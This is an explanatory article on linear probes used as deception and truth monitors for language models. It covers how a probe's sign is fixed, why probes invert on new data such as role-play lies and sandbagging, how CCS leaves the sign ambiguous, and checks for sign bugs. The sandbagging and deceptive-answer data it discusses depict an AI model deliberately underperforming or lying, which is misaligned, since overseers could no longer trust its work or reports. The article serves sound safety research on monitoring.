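# What the sign and direction of a linear probe mean, and how to check them

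## How a linear probe gets its direction, its sign and its score

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the internal numbers of a neural network, usually a large language model, to detect some property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a statement is true or an answer is dishonest. The probe multiplies each internal number by a weight and adds the results to get a single score. Researchers then label one end of the scale "true" or "deceptive". AI safety researchers hope to use such probes as monitors because they take little compute to run and do not depend on the model's self-reports. The label must be correct for this to work, but a probe that worked well on its original data sometimes ranks new examples in the wrong order.

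Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built one such deception probe in 2025 from a single question. They asked a model "Are you being deceptive?", recorded its activations at the answers "Yes" and "No", and subtracted the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the probe to new material. Llama 3.3 70B answered factual questions truthfully as an ordinary assistant, then falsely while playing one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The probe should have rated the false answers as more deceptive, but it scored 0.196 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This means it rated a random truthful answer as more deceptive than a random false one about four times in five.

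A useless probe would have scored about 0.5, so a score of 0.196 means the probe picked up some signal. The "deception" label may be on the wrong end of the probe's direction. It is also possible that the probe never measured deception, or that the model's activations behave differently when it is in character. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of how the score was produced.

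### Layers, tokens and the score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Most probes use the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

Before fitting a probe, the researcher has to pick a layer and a token. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use the final token, because an activation can reflect only the text up to its own position, and the final token's activation can therefore reflect the whole statement. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) average over all but the last five tokens of a response. Their fitting examples pair a factual statement with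 an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They cut the statement off before the fact is complete, as in "The blue whale is the...", so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement is true.

These choices can reverse a result, so "the deception probe for Llama" means very little without the layer and the token. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes to statements like "The city of Paris is in France", and from layer 4 onward the probes separated true from false almost perfectly. On negated statements ("is not in"), the same probes scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but scores recovered in the middle layers. In the opening case, the deception probe scores 0.196 at layer 36, while von Klinski and colleagues report 0.470, which is close to guessing, for the version at layer 5.

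Given an activation h, the score is

s = w·h + b

where w is a vector of weights, one per number in the activation, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and sums them. With w = (2, −1), h = (1.5, 1) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The probe direction is w considered as an arrow in activation space: move an activation along the arrow and its score rises, move it at right angles and the score stays put. The sign is the choice of which way the arrow points, and so of which end receives the concept's name.

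The constant b shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order. Some researchers drop b and instead subtract the average activation μ from every example. This is equivalent to setting b = −w·μ, since w·(h − μ) = w·h − w·μ.

### Where the direction comes from

Logistic regression is the most common way to get w. It turns the score into a probability with the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and finds the w and b that make the observed labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The labels alone determine the sign. Because 1 − σ(s) = σ(−s), swapping the codes 0 and 1 in the fitting data produces −w and −b and changes nothing else. The positive end therefore means "resembles whatever the researcher coded as 1". In the probes of Natarajan and colleagues, the label records which instruction the model received, and "deceptive" is their interpretation of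 that label.

The difference of class means needs no search. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative ones, and subtract:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

The labels also determine this sign, because swapping them swaps the two means. The "Are you being deceptive?" probe is the smallest possible case, with one example in each class. Von Klinski and colleagues describe its direction as the reverse of the intuitive one and say that its developers chose it based on their empirical results.

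Linear discriminant analysis corrects that difference for the ways in which activations vary within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the examples after subtracting each class's own mean. Its inverse reduces the weight on directions where activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons, such as topic. The labels fix the sign in the same way. The correction depends on new data having the same spread as the fitting data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses it only when the test examples come from the same distribution, and otherwise uses the plain difference.

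Unsupervised methods find a direction without labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the direction along which the activations vary most. The opposite direction has exactly the same variance, so the sign is arbitrary. The direction may also be unrelated to truth. Marks and Tegmark found that the leading components often separate simple true statements from simple false ones. But when they took activations at the last word instead of the full stop, the components sometimes grouped statements by that word, with everything ending in "China" in one cluster. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers, also leaves the sign arbitrary. *How well do truth probes generalise?* compares eight probe methods and classes four of them as unsupervised, but notes in a footnote that labels were used to choose their sign.

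Labels fix a probe's sign only for the data it was fitted on. For a difference-of-means probe, w = μ₊ − μ₋, so the average score of the positive fitting examples exceeds that of the negatives by w·(μ₊ − μ₋), which is the squared length of w and cannot be negative. On a second dataset with class means ν₊ and ν₋, the gap for the same w is w·(ν₊ − ν₋). If the two difference vectors are more than 90 degrees apart, this gap is negative, and the new positives score below the new negatives on average, even when the code is correct. Transfer means using a probe on a second dataset without refitting it. An inversion occurs when the probe ranks the classes correctly on the original dataset but in reverse order on the second.

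### AUROC by hand

The 0.196 is an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. An AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half.

Suppose two positive examples score 2.0 and 0.5, and three negative ones score 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. That makes six pairs of one positive and one negative. The positive at 2.0 beats all three negatives, for 3 points. The positive at 0.5 loses to 1.0, ties with 0.5 and beats −1.0, for 1.5 points. The AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

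Multiplying every score by −1 puts the positives at −2.0 and −0.5 and the negatives at −1.0, −0.5 and 1.0. The positive at −2.0 loses to all three negatives. The positive at −0.5 beats −1.0, ties with −0.5 and loses to 1.0. That makes 1.5 wins in 6 pairs, or 0.25, which is 1 − 0.75. Reversing the scores always gives 1 minus the original result, because wins and losses swap and each tie still counts as half. Keeping the scores and swapping the labels has the same effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) applies this to a task in which two candidate labels are exact opposites, so a probe that scores 0.006 as a detector of one must score 0.994 as a detector of the other.

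Five examples are far too few for a real test, and a below-chance AUROC from a small sample may be luck. With two positives and three negatives, a probe that assigned random scores without ties would get an AUROC of 1/6 or lower one time in five.

Neither luck nor a wrong sign explains the opening case. Von Klinski and colleagues ran the same probe, with the same sign, on four more test sets. The right-hand column is one minus their figure.

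| Test set | AUROC as reported | After reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers as assistant, false ones in character | 0.196 | 0.804 |
| Same answers, all placed after the character's prompt | 0.655 | 0.345 |
| Context makes the false answer more likely | 0.643 | 0.357 |
| Character privately holds the false belief | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| False answer obeys a formatting instruction, true one breaks it | 0.956 | 0.044 |

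Reversing the sign improves the results in the first and fourth rows but worsens them in the other three. Whatever this probe measures correlates positively with truthfulness in some settings and negatively in others, so neither sign makes the probe a lie detector.

### Accuracy and its threshold

Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold above which an example counts as positive. In the hand-worked example, a threshold of 0 classifies both positives and one negative correctly, for an accuracy of 60%. Suppose the probe is then applied to text on another topic and every score rises by 10. The AUROC is still 0.75 because the order of the scores hasn't changed. But all five examples now score above the threshold, so only the two positives are classified correctly and accuracy drops to 40%, worse than a coin flip. The probe needs a new threshold, and reversing it would be a mistake.

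If a probe ranks a balanced test set perfectly, shifted scores alone cannot push its accuracy below 50%, because any threshold gets at least one class entirely right. A balanced accuracy below 50% means that a larger share of negatives than of positives scores above the threshold. This can happen even with an AUROC above 0.5, if the ranking is good overall but bad near the threshold.

Marks and Tegmark centre their data so that a general shift doesn't put every example on one side of the threshold. *How well do truth probes generalise?* mostly compares the possible answers to a single question and checks whether the correct one scores higher, which needs no threshold. If a paper reports only below-chance accuracy at a fixed threshold, readers can't tell whether the ranking failed.

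### Recoverable, correctly named, used

Three claims that people may infer from a good AUROC each need separate evidence: that the information is present in the activations, that the positive end of the direction means what its name implies, and that the model uses this direction to produce its answer.

The first claim, that the information is linearly recoverable, is the weakest, because it requires only that some linear probe separate the two classes on the data in question. When a probe fails to transfer, the natural check is to fit a new one on the new data. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, fitted a deception probe on Gemma 3 4B that scored 0.998 on its own test set and 0.215 on examples from MASK, a benchmark of statements that contradict the model's apparent beliefs. A probe fitted on MASK scored 1.00 on those examples. (The paper's figures deserve some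 caution. For its largest model, the six individual cross-dataset scores average about 0.42, but the summary gives 0.60.) *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports a similar gap without the reversal. Transferred probes scored 0.606 to 0.874 on three deception tests, and probes fitted on the target data scored 0.869 to 0.950. A poor transfer score is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, and a score well below 0.5 on a decent sample is even evidence that something related to the label remains recoverable.

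It is harder to show that a probe is named correctly, and a high score on the original data is weak evidence that it is. Kumar produced "deceptive" examples by instructing the model to lie, but in 29 to 41% of them the model may not have lied, because it gave the right answer anyway. A probe that detected lies in the output should have done worse on those examples. For the 4B model, the probe scored 0.998 where the model had lied and 0.999 where it had answered correctly. The probe separates the instruction to deceive from the instruction to be honest. Kumar allows that this might still be a sign of intent, which could be useful for monitoring, but "the model's answer is a lie" is the wrong name for what the probe detects.

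A probe can easily recover information that the model's later layers mostly don't use, so whether the model uses the direction is a separate, causal question. The usual test is steering, which means adding the direction to the activations and checking whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark did this in LLaMA-2-13B with false statements about Spanish words, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. Two probes fitted on the same statements about cities classified the Spanish examples about equally well, but steering scored 0.13 with the logistic regression direction and 0.77 with the difference of means. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found a direction that predicts truth across all the domains it tested, but steering along it slightly degraded the model's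 answers.

### Four explanations for a score below chance

A probe can score below 0.5 for several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same probe. The cause may lie outside the model: an unsupervised method returned an arbitrary sign, someone coded the labels backwards, or the evaluation used a bad threshold or a tiny sample. The probe may also track a different label from the intended one because the two agreed throughout the fitting data. For example, a probe meant to detect truth may track obedience to instructions, and its ranking then reverses on data where the two labels are opposed. Or the probe may have been right about its original data, but further training or a different context has since changed the model's representation, so that the same concept now points the opposite way along the same line. Finally, there may be no shared direction at all. The model might represent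 lies about geography and lies about insider trading in unrelated ways, in which case a direction fitted to one could happen to score below 0.5 on the other.

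## The view that sign is a convention and a reversed classifier still works

The simplest response to a below-chance probe is to reverse its sign. This turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9 without new activations or refitting. The only information needed is which class should score higher.

The same holds for yes/no answers. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of the examples in each of two equally common classes. Each answer then carries about 0.53 bits of information about the true label, where 1 bit would settle the label and a coin flip carries 0. A classifier that correctly labels only 10% of each class also provides about 0.53 bits per answer, because someone who knows it is reversed can swap "yes" and "no". On this view, 0.5 is the worst possible accuracy, and a probe with an accuracy of 0.1 is as good as one with 0.9 once its labels are swapped.

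Research on truth probes offers a precedent for treating the sign as a convention. One of its best-known methods leaves the sign undetermined by design, and researchers assign it afterwards.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a truth probe without labels. It avoids labels because people cannot always judge whether a model's answers are right. Instead, it relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

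We can write a yes/no question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Exactly one of the two texts is correct. We then run both through the model and record the activations, φ⁺ for the "Yes" text and φ⁻ for the "No" text, and repeat this for many questions.

The texts in each pair differ in both their last word and their truth, so a probe could easily detect the word instead of the truth. To prevent this, one can subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation, which gives the two groups the same average.

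Next, a linear probe turns each activation into a probability, p = σ(θ·φ + b), where θ is the weight vector. Call the results p⁺ and p⁻. CCS searches for the θ and b that minimise the sum of two terms, averaged over all the questions:

L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

L_confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises any pair in which neither probability is close to 0. The first term is still needed because a probe could make the second term zero by outputting 0 for everything. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. With 0.5 for both it is 0.25, and with 0 for both it is 1.

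Finally, the probe answers the question by combining the two probabilities:

p̃ = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

In the example, p̃ is 0.9, which looks like a confident "Yes". Swapping the two probabilities, so that p⁺ = 0.1 and p⁻ = 0.9, leaves the loss at 0.01 but changes p̃ to 0.1, a confident "No". Both terms of the loss are symmetric in p⁺ and p⁻, so swapping them never changes the loss. The loss favors probes that give the two texts opposite answers, and a probe that labels every true statement false does this as well as one that labels them all true.

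Reversing a linear probe's weights makes this swap. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) showed that p̃ exceeds 0.5 exactly when θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻) is positive. The constant b cancels out, so replacing θ with −θ reverses every answer.

Reversing both θ and b turns every p into 1 − p, but this leaves the loss as Burns and colleagues wrote it unchanged only if p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. After the reversal, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8, and the loss is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, traced the difference to the confidence term, which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Their corrected term squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives a total loss of 0.02 both before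 and after the reversal. The original loss favors low outputs whether "Yes" or "No" is the right answer, so this asymmetry doesn't help identify the truth.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes/no feature of the questions, whether or not it is related to truth. The probe outputs 1 and 0 for the pair when the feature is present, and 0 and 1 when it is absent. For ten questions, there are 1,024 ways to assign the answers with zero loss, though a linear probe can't necessarily produce all of them, and the theorem leaves open which one the search will find. Choosing a sign only decides between one assignment and its exact opposite, so that one bit is enough only if the search has already found truth.

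### Choosing the sign afterwards

Burns and colleagues used labels to choose the sign. On each test set, they computed the accuracy for both ways of naming the two groups and kept the higher one. Farquhar and colleagues call this step truth-disambiguation and also apply it to other unsupervised methods, including PCA. Scored this way, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers corrected for bias towards one answer.

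The rule is harmless when testing whether two groups exist, but it is a problem when testing whether a probe transfers. Burns and colleagues fitted a CCS probe on Amazon reviews and reported an average accuracy of 71.8% on other datasets. If the probe had answered only 28% of the questions correctly on one of those datasets, the rule would have counted it as 72%, so we can't tell from the high transfer scores whether the probe kept its sign.

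Burns and colleagues also describe a way to choose the sign without labels, although only in principle. The method starts with two statements that the probe puts in opposite groups, such as "Cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain". If the groups are truth and falsehood, exactly one of the statements is true, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The group where the probe puts the "and" statement is the false group.

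This test requires the model to track the truth of compound statements and the probe to work on them too. It also depends on the assumption that the groups are truth and falsehood. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent other people's beliefs, and someone's beliefs about cats and Paris follow much the same logic as the facts. A probe that tracked a character's beliefs could presumably pass the test, and its "true" end would then correspond to whatever the character believes.

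An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how truth-disambiguation can go wrong. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to classify the topics of short texts. The prompt included answers from a character called Alice, who deliberately gave wrong answers about companies and right answers about every other topic. Half of the test texts were about companies. A probe that tracked Alice's answers perfectly would therefore be 50% accurate with either sign, and truth-disambiguation on the whole set would choose the sign effectively at random. To avoid this, Farquhar and colleagues chose the sign using only the texts about other topics and kept it for the company texts. With the sign fixed, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies.

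The undetermined sign matters even more when researchers use CCS to judge a model's values. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to pairs of safe and harmful statements in 16 models. They call the pattern "safe-aligned" when the probe gives a high probability to the safe statement and a low one to the harmful statement, and "harm-aligned" when the reverse holds. In their illustration, where each statement is followed by "Yes", the safe statement gets 0.92 and the harmful one 0.11 in a safe-aligned model, compared with 0.14 and 0.91 in a harm-aligned model.

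Reversing the first probe gives 0.08 and 0.89, which is nearly the second pattern. The paper's two new measures don't show which sign is correct. Replacing every p with 1 − p leaves Polar Consistency exactly the same. It also leaves the Contradiction Index the same if the "Yes" and "No" probabilities for each statement add up to 1. These measures can show that a probe treats safe and harmful statements as opposites, but researchers need separate evidence for the sign to say that the model internally favours the harmful ones.

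### What random probes score

If a probe is scored on the better of its two labellings, it cannot score below 50%, and a probe that guesses at random will average slightly more than that. On 400 questions, the test set size for most of the datasets used by Burns and colleagues, random guessing averages about 52%.

Random probes do much better than this. Fry and colleagues tested 10 random weight vectors without training them. Across five datasets and four sets of activations, these random probes averaged 64%, compared with 71% for CCS and 87% for probes fitted with labels. With GPT-Neo activations, the random probes scored slightly higher than CCS, 56.0% against 55.1%. In an earlier replication of CCS, random probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets.

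Being free to reverse the classifier accounts for only about two of those extra percentage points on a test set of 400. The rest must come from the activations. When two texts differ only in the answer, much of the difference between their activations has to do with which answer is correct, and a random direction is almost never exactly perpendicular to that difference. About half of all random directions point partly towards the true answers, and the other half point partly away and would score below chance if nobody reversed them.

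A random direction that scores 36% becomes a 64% classifier when reversed, which supports the view that sign is a convention. But if the researcher chose a probe's sign on the test set, its accuracy should be compared with that of arbitrary directions whose signs were chosen the same way, rather than with chance, and 64% may be no better than those directions achieve.

### The price of one bit

A researcher who has a few labelled examples can choose the sign by majority vote: keep the sign if the probe is right about most of them and reverse it otherwise. Suppose that with the correct sign the probe is right 80% of the time, and that there are five labelled examples. The vote picks the wrong sign if the probe is right about two or fewer of them, which has a probability of

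0.2⁵ + 5(0.8)(0.2⁴) + 10(0.8²)(0.2³) ≈ 0.058

So the vote fails 5.8% of the time, which lowers the average accuracy only from 80% to 76.5%. But that loss comes entirely from the failed votes. About 16 times out of 17 the researcher gets the full 80%, and otherwise gets a monitor that misclassifies four out of five examples.

Weaker probes need more labeled examples to determine the sign. If the correct sign gives only 60% accuracy, choosing the sign from five examples gives the wrong one 32% of the time, and using 25 examples still gives the wrong one 15% of the time. Getting the error down to about 5% takes roughly 65 examples.

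There is another price if the researcher chooses the sign on the same data that supplies the final score. With no signal and no ties, the AUROC for n₊ positives and n₋ negatives has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

√[(n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12n₊n₋)]

With 20 positives and 20 negatives, the AUROC of a probe that has learned nothing has a standard deviation of 0.092 around 0.5. Reporting the higher of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC turns every deviation below 0.5 into one above it, so the average reported score is about 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.092 = 0.574. With 200 examples in each class, the average falls to about 0.523. Choosing the sign on one set of examples and reporting the score on another removes this bias.

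### Role-play probes on sandbagging data

A test from August 2026 shows how well reversal can work and what can hinder it. A researcher fitted deception probes on role-playing dialogues and applied them to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Both datasets came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which had produced the responses with Llama 3.3 70B. The researcher ran the same text through five smaller models and averaged the activations over each response, at a layer just over a quarter of the way through each model. The role-playing data contained 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues, and the sandbagging data contained 512 honest and 420 deceptive responses.

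| Model | AUROC on sandbagging | After reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 | 0.814 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 | 0.795 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 | 0.779 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 | 0.727 |

The standard errors were between 0.012 and 0.016, so even the score closest to chance is about 14 standard errors below 0.5, which sampling noise can't explain. The reversal also appears in all five models, across both model families, so a researcher who found the right sign on one Llama model could have used it on the Gemma models. However, the five results aren't fully independent, because every model read the same responses. None of the small models was being deceptive itself.

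The test's author objects that this does not fix the problem in general, because choosing the right sign for a new dataset requires labelled examples from that dataset. In the laboratory, that requirement is easy to meet. With five random pairs, each containing one deceptive and one honest response, choosing the sign that ranks most pairs correctly would give the wrong sign about 3% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 13% for Gemma-2-9B.

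The objection has much more force for a deployed monitor, because a deception monitor is meant to find deceptive responses that nobody has labelled. Its developers could label examples of the kinds of deception they already know about, but labels of that sort from the role-playing data gave the wrong sign for sandbagging. Reversing the probe permanently would make it fail on role-playing. The Llama-3.1-8B probe scored 0.937 on held-out role-playing dialogues with its original sign, so it would score 0.063 after reversal. Anyone using the monitor on both kinds of deception would need to know which kind they were dealing with before they could interpret a score.

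If labels from the new dataset are available, fitting a new probe may be a better use of them than reversing the old one. New probes fitted on the sandbagging data scored 0.99 to 1.00, compared with 0.73 to 0.84 for reversal. Fitting takes more labels than choosing a sign, so the old probe still has an advantage when labels are very scarce. The near-perfect scores may also be misleading. Even probes on the 1B model reached them, and the author suggests the probes may rely on shortcuts such as formatting, since the sandbagging data consists of multiple-choice answers and the role-playing data of free-form dialogue. The test doesn't show why the ranking reverses.

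### Low scores with nothing to reverse

Reversal helps only if the low score reflects a stable relation between the activations and the labels, and some low scores are just noise. With 20 examples in each class, about 1 in 20 probes with no signal will have an AUROC outside 0.32 to 0.68, so a score of 0.35 in such a test is weak evidence of a stable relation. A researcher who runs 30 transfer tests with no signal should expect about 15 to score below 0.5.

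Cross-validation can produce an AUROC far below 0.5 without any signal. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the researcher removes one example, fits the probe on the rest, scores the removed example, and repeats this for every example. Suppose a data set has 10 positives and 10 negatives, and the predictor ignores the activations and outputs the share of positives in its training data. Removing a positive leaves 9 positives among 19 examples, so the removed positive scores 9/19, or 0.474. Removing a negative leaves 10 positives among 19, so the removed negative scores 10/19, or 0.526. Every positive scores below every negative, so the AUROC is 0.

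By the one-bit argument, this is a perfect classifier with the wrong sign. Reversing it gives an AUROC of 1, even though it never uses the activations. The removed example's label leaks into the score because it affects the mix of labels in the remaining 19. On new data, the predictor would give every example the same score, so the AUROC would be 0.5 with either sign.

A real probe can behave the same way when its activations carry little signal, because the constant b adjusts to the share of positives in the training data. Each of the 20 fits has its own b, so pooling the scores into one ranking compares numbers on slightly different scales. Removing one positive and one negative together fixes this. The training data then always has 9 of each, both removed examples score 0.5, and the tie gives an AUROC of 0.5.

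The weights can cause the same problem without any help from b. Take a difference-of-means probe, and suppose that the 10 positives and the 10 negatives happen to have exactly the same average activation, m. Remove a positive with activation h. The other nine positives now average m − (h − m)/9, which lies slightly on the far side of m from h. The negatives still average m, so the direction is

w = μ₊ − μ₋ = −(h − m)/9

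The removed positive's score, measured from m, is w·(h − m) = −|h − m|²/9, which is below zero. A removed negative's score is +|h − m|²/9, so the AUROC is again 0. In most samples the two averages differ by chance and the effect is weaker, but matching the two classes, for instance by using the same cities in the true and false statements, brings a dataset closer to this case.

An ordinary split into training and test data can have the same defect. Suppose a dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false, and a random split puts eight of them in the training data. If those eight include all five true ones, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that learned to associate "India" with "true" will get both wrong.

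One researcher offered this explanation for a result with LLaMA-2-13B. The researcher shuffled the model's weights to see what probes could still find, then fitted probes on 80% of about 3,000 statements about cities. Some probes scored below 50% on the remaining 20%. Each activation had 5,120 numbers, more than there were training statements, so the probes could easily fit accidental patterns like the one with India. In a rerun on a different dataset with 10,000 examples, the scores far below 50% did not recur. A researcher can also avoid the problem by putting all the statements about any one country in either the training set or the test set.

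### Ruling out a sign bug

The most common cause of a reversed score is a coding mistake. Scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, sorts text labels alphabetically and treats the later one as positive, so a probe fitted on the labels "deceptive" and "honest" gives high scores to honesty. A researcher who expects the opposite will get 1 minus the correct AUROC on every dataset, including the one used for fitting, which makes the mistake easy to spot.

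A mistake that affects only one dataset is harder to spot. If someone had swapped the labels of the sandbagging data, a new probe fitted on that data would still score 0.99, because fitting works equally well with either coding. Only the transfer from role-playing would look reversed. The August 2026 test began by recomputing nine of Apollo Research's published AUROCs from its released scores. The values matched exactly, which makes this kind of mix-up less likely.

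Zhou and Wang (2026) give a fuller example of how to exclude such errors in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, which tests scores meant to separate photographs from AI-generated images. One score adds random noise to an image and measures how similar the original and noisy versions are in the representations of DINOv2, a pretrained image model. The assumption is that photographs change less than generated images do. The score has no weights fitted to labelled images, so its sign comes entirely from this assumption.

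Zhou and Wang compared 800 photographs with 100 images from each of seven generators. At a noise level of 0.05, the score's AUROC was above chance for five generators (0.587 to 0.931) and below chance for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.408) and Wukong (0.445). With samples of this size, the AUROC of a score with no signal has a standard deviation of about 0.03. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 result is three standard deviations below 0.5, but the Wukong result is slightly less than two below and, taken alone, might be noise.

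To rule out a bug, Zhou and Wang first noted that one formula scored every image. A wrong sign in that formula would have reversed all seven generators, but five were the right way round. They then compared the raw similarities, which averaged 0.9465 for photographs, 0.9568 for Stable Diffusion images and 0.9531 for Wukong images. The other five generators all averaged lower than the photographs. So images from Stable Diffusion and Wukong did change less than photographs, on average, when noise was added. In all 21 combinations of generator and noise level, comparing the averages correctly predicted whether the AUROC was above or below 0.5.

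They also scored all the images again with a separate script and new random noise, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.989. They recomputed every AUROC with an independent program that counts pairs, as in the hand calculation with five examples, and got the same results.

The scores at different noise levels are further evidence against a labelling mistake, because swapped labels would have reversed a generator's score at every level. With the same images and labels, all seven generators scored above 0.5 at a noise level of 0.01, though Stable Diffusion scored only 0.534. At 0.3, six of the seven scored below 0.5, and Stable Diffusion (0.149) and Wukong (0.169) scored far too low for chance to explain.

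A researcher can run the same checks on a linear probe by comparing the average raw score of each class, counting pairs with separate code, and applying one frozen probe to several datasets. The "Are you being deceptive?" probe passes the last check because it was reversed on only some of its test sets.

Even if the code has no bug, neither sign works for all seven generators at the 0.05 noise level. The original sign ranks images from two of them the wrong way round, and the reversed sign does the same to the other five. Zhou and Wang recommend checking the sign separately for each family of generators before anyone uses a detector. But choosing the right sign for an image requires knowing which generator, or at least which family, it came from, and a detector has to work on images of unknown origin.

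## The view that the probe learned another label that agreed with the intended one

An inverted probe may accurately detect something other than what its name suggests, such as obedience instead of truth. Developers train chat models to tell the truth and to follow instructions, so the true answers in a dataset are often the obedient ones too. If the model later obeys an instruction to give a false answer, a probe that tracks obedience will score that answer above the true one.

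This agreement between two labels on the fitting data is called aliasing. Changing the probe's sign doesn't fix it, because reversing a probe that detects obedience only makes it detect disobedience. On this view, the probe was named after the wrong label, and finding the mistake requires data on which the candidate labels disagree.

### Sentences containing "not"

In an early case, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier (a small neural network, not a linear probe) to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. All their statements were affirmative, and the classifier failed when Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tried it on negated ones. According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had learned a feature that correlated with truth in its training data but not elsewhere.

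For example, the probe may have learned how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark measured how the truth of a statement correlates with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it.

| Statements | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| "The city of … is in …" | 0.85 |
| "The city of … is not in …" | −0.63 |
| "The Spanish word … means …" | 0.95 |
| "The Spanish word … does not mean …" | −0.89 |

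The negative values arise because, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, even though "France" makes the sentence false. A probe that tracked probability would therefore appear to track truth on the affirmative sentences and falsehood on the negated ones.

Marks and Tegmark deliberately fitted probes to the probability of text instead of its truth. They used 10,000 passages of non-factual text, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, and fitted the probes to tell the two endings apart. These probes classified the affirmative Spanish statements accurately but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. They also transferred worse overall than probes fitted on true and false statements, so truth probes must pick up something beyond probability.

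### A model with two directions

Bürger and colleagues give a formula for what happens with negation. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p, the polarity, be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then approximately

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and polarity. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for affirmative sentences and from true to false for negated ones.

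The product τ·p has a plain meaning, which four sentences make clear.

| Sentence | τ | p | τ·p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The product τ·p is +1 whenever the city is in the country, whether the sentence affirms or denies it, so t_P accurately detects that fact. On affirmative sentences τ and τ·p are the same label, so affirmative data alone can't show which one a probe tracks.

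The formula also predicts when a probe will invert. For affirmative sentences, the true ones average μ + t_G + t_P and the false ones μ − t_G − t_P. A difference-of-means probe fitted on them has the direction

w = 2(t_G + t_P)

For negated sentences the difference between true and false is 2(t_G − t_P). The gap between the average scores of true and false negated sentences is the dot product of the two:

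w·2(t_G − t_P) = 4(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The cross terms cancel, so the result holds at any angle between t_G and t_P. If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still ranks negated sentences correctly on average. If they are equally long, it can't separate the averages, and if t_P is longer, it ranks negated sentences in the wrong order on average. For example, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), the gap is 4(1 − 4) = −12.

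Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B and tested them on topics left out of the fit. Scores along t_G had AUROCs close to 1 for both affirmative and negated sentences. Scores along t_P had AUROCs close to 1 for affirmative sentences and close to 0 for negated ones. A direction fitted on affirmative sentences alone failed to separate true negated sentences from false ones, as the formula predicts when t_G and t_P have similar lengths.

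### How the balance shifts with depth

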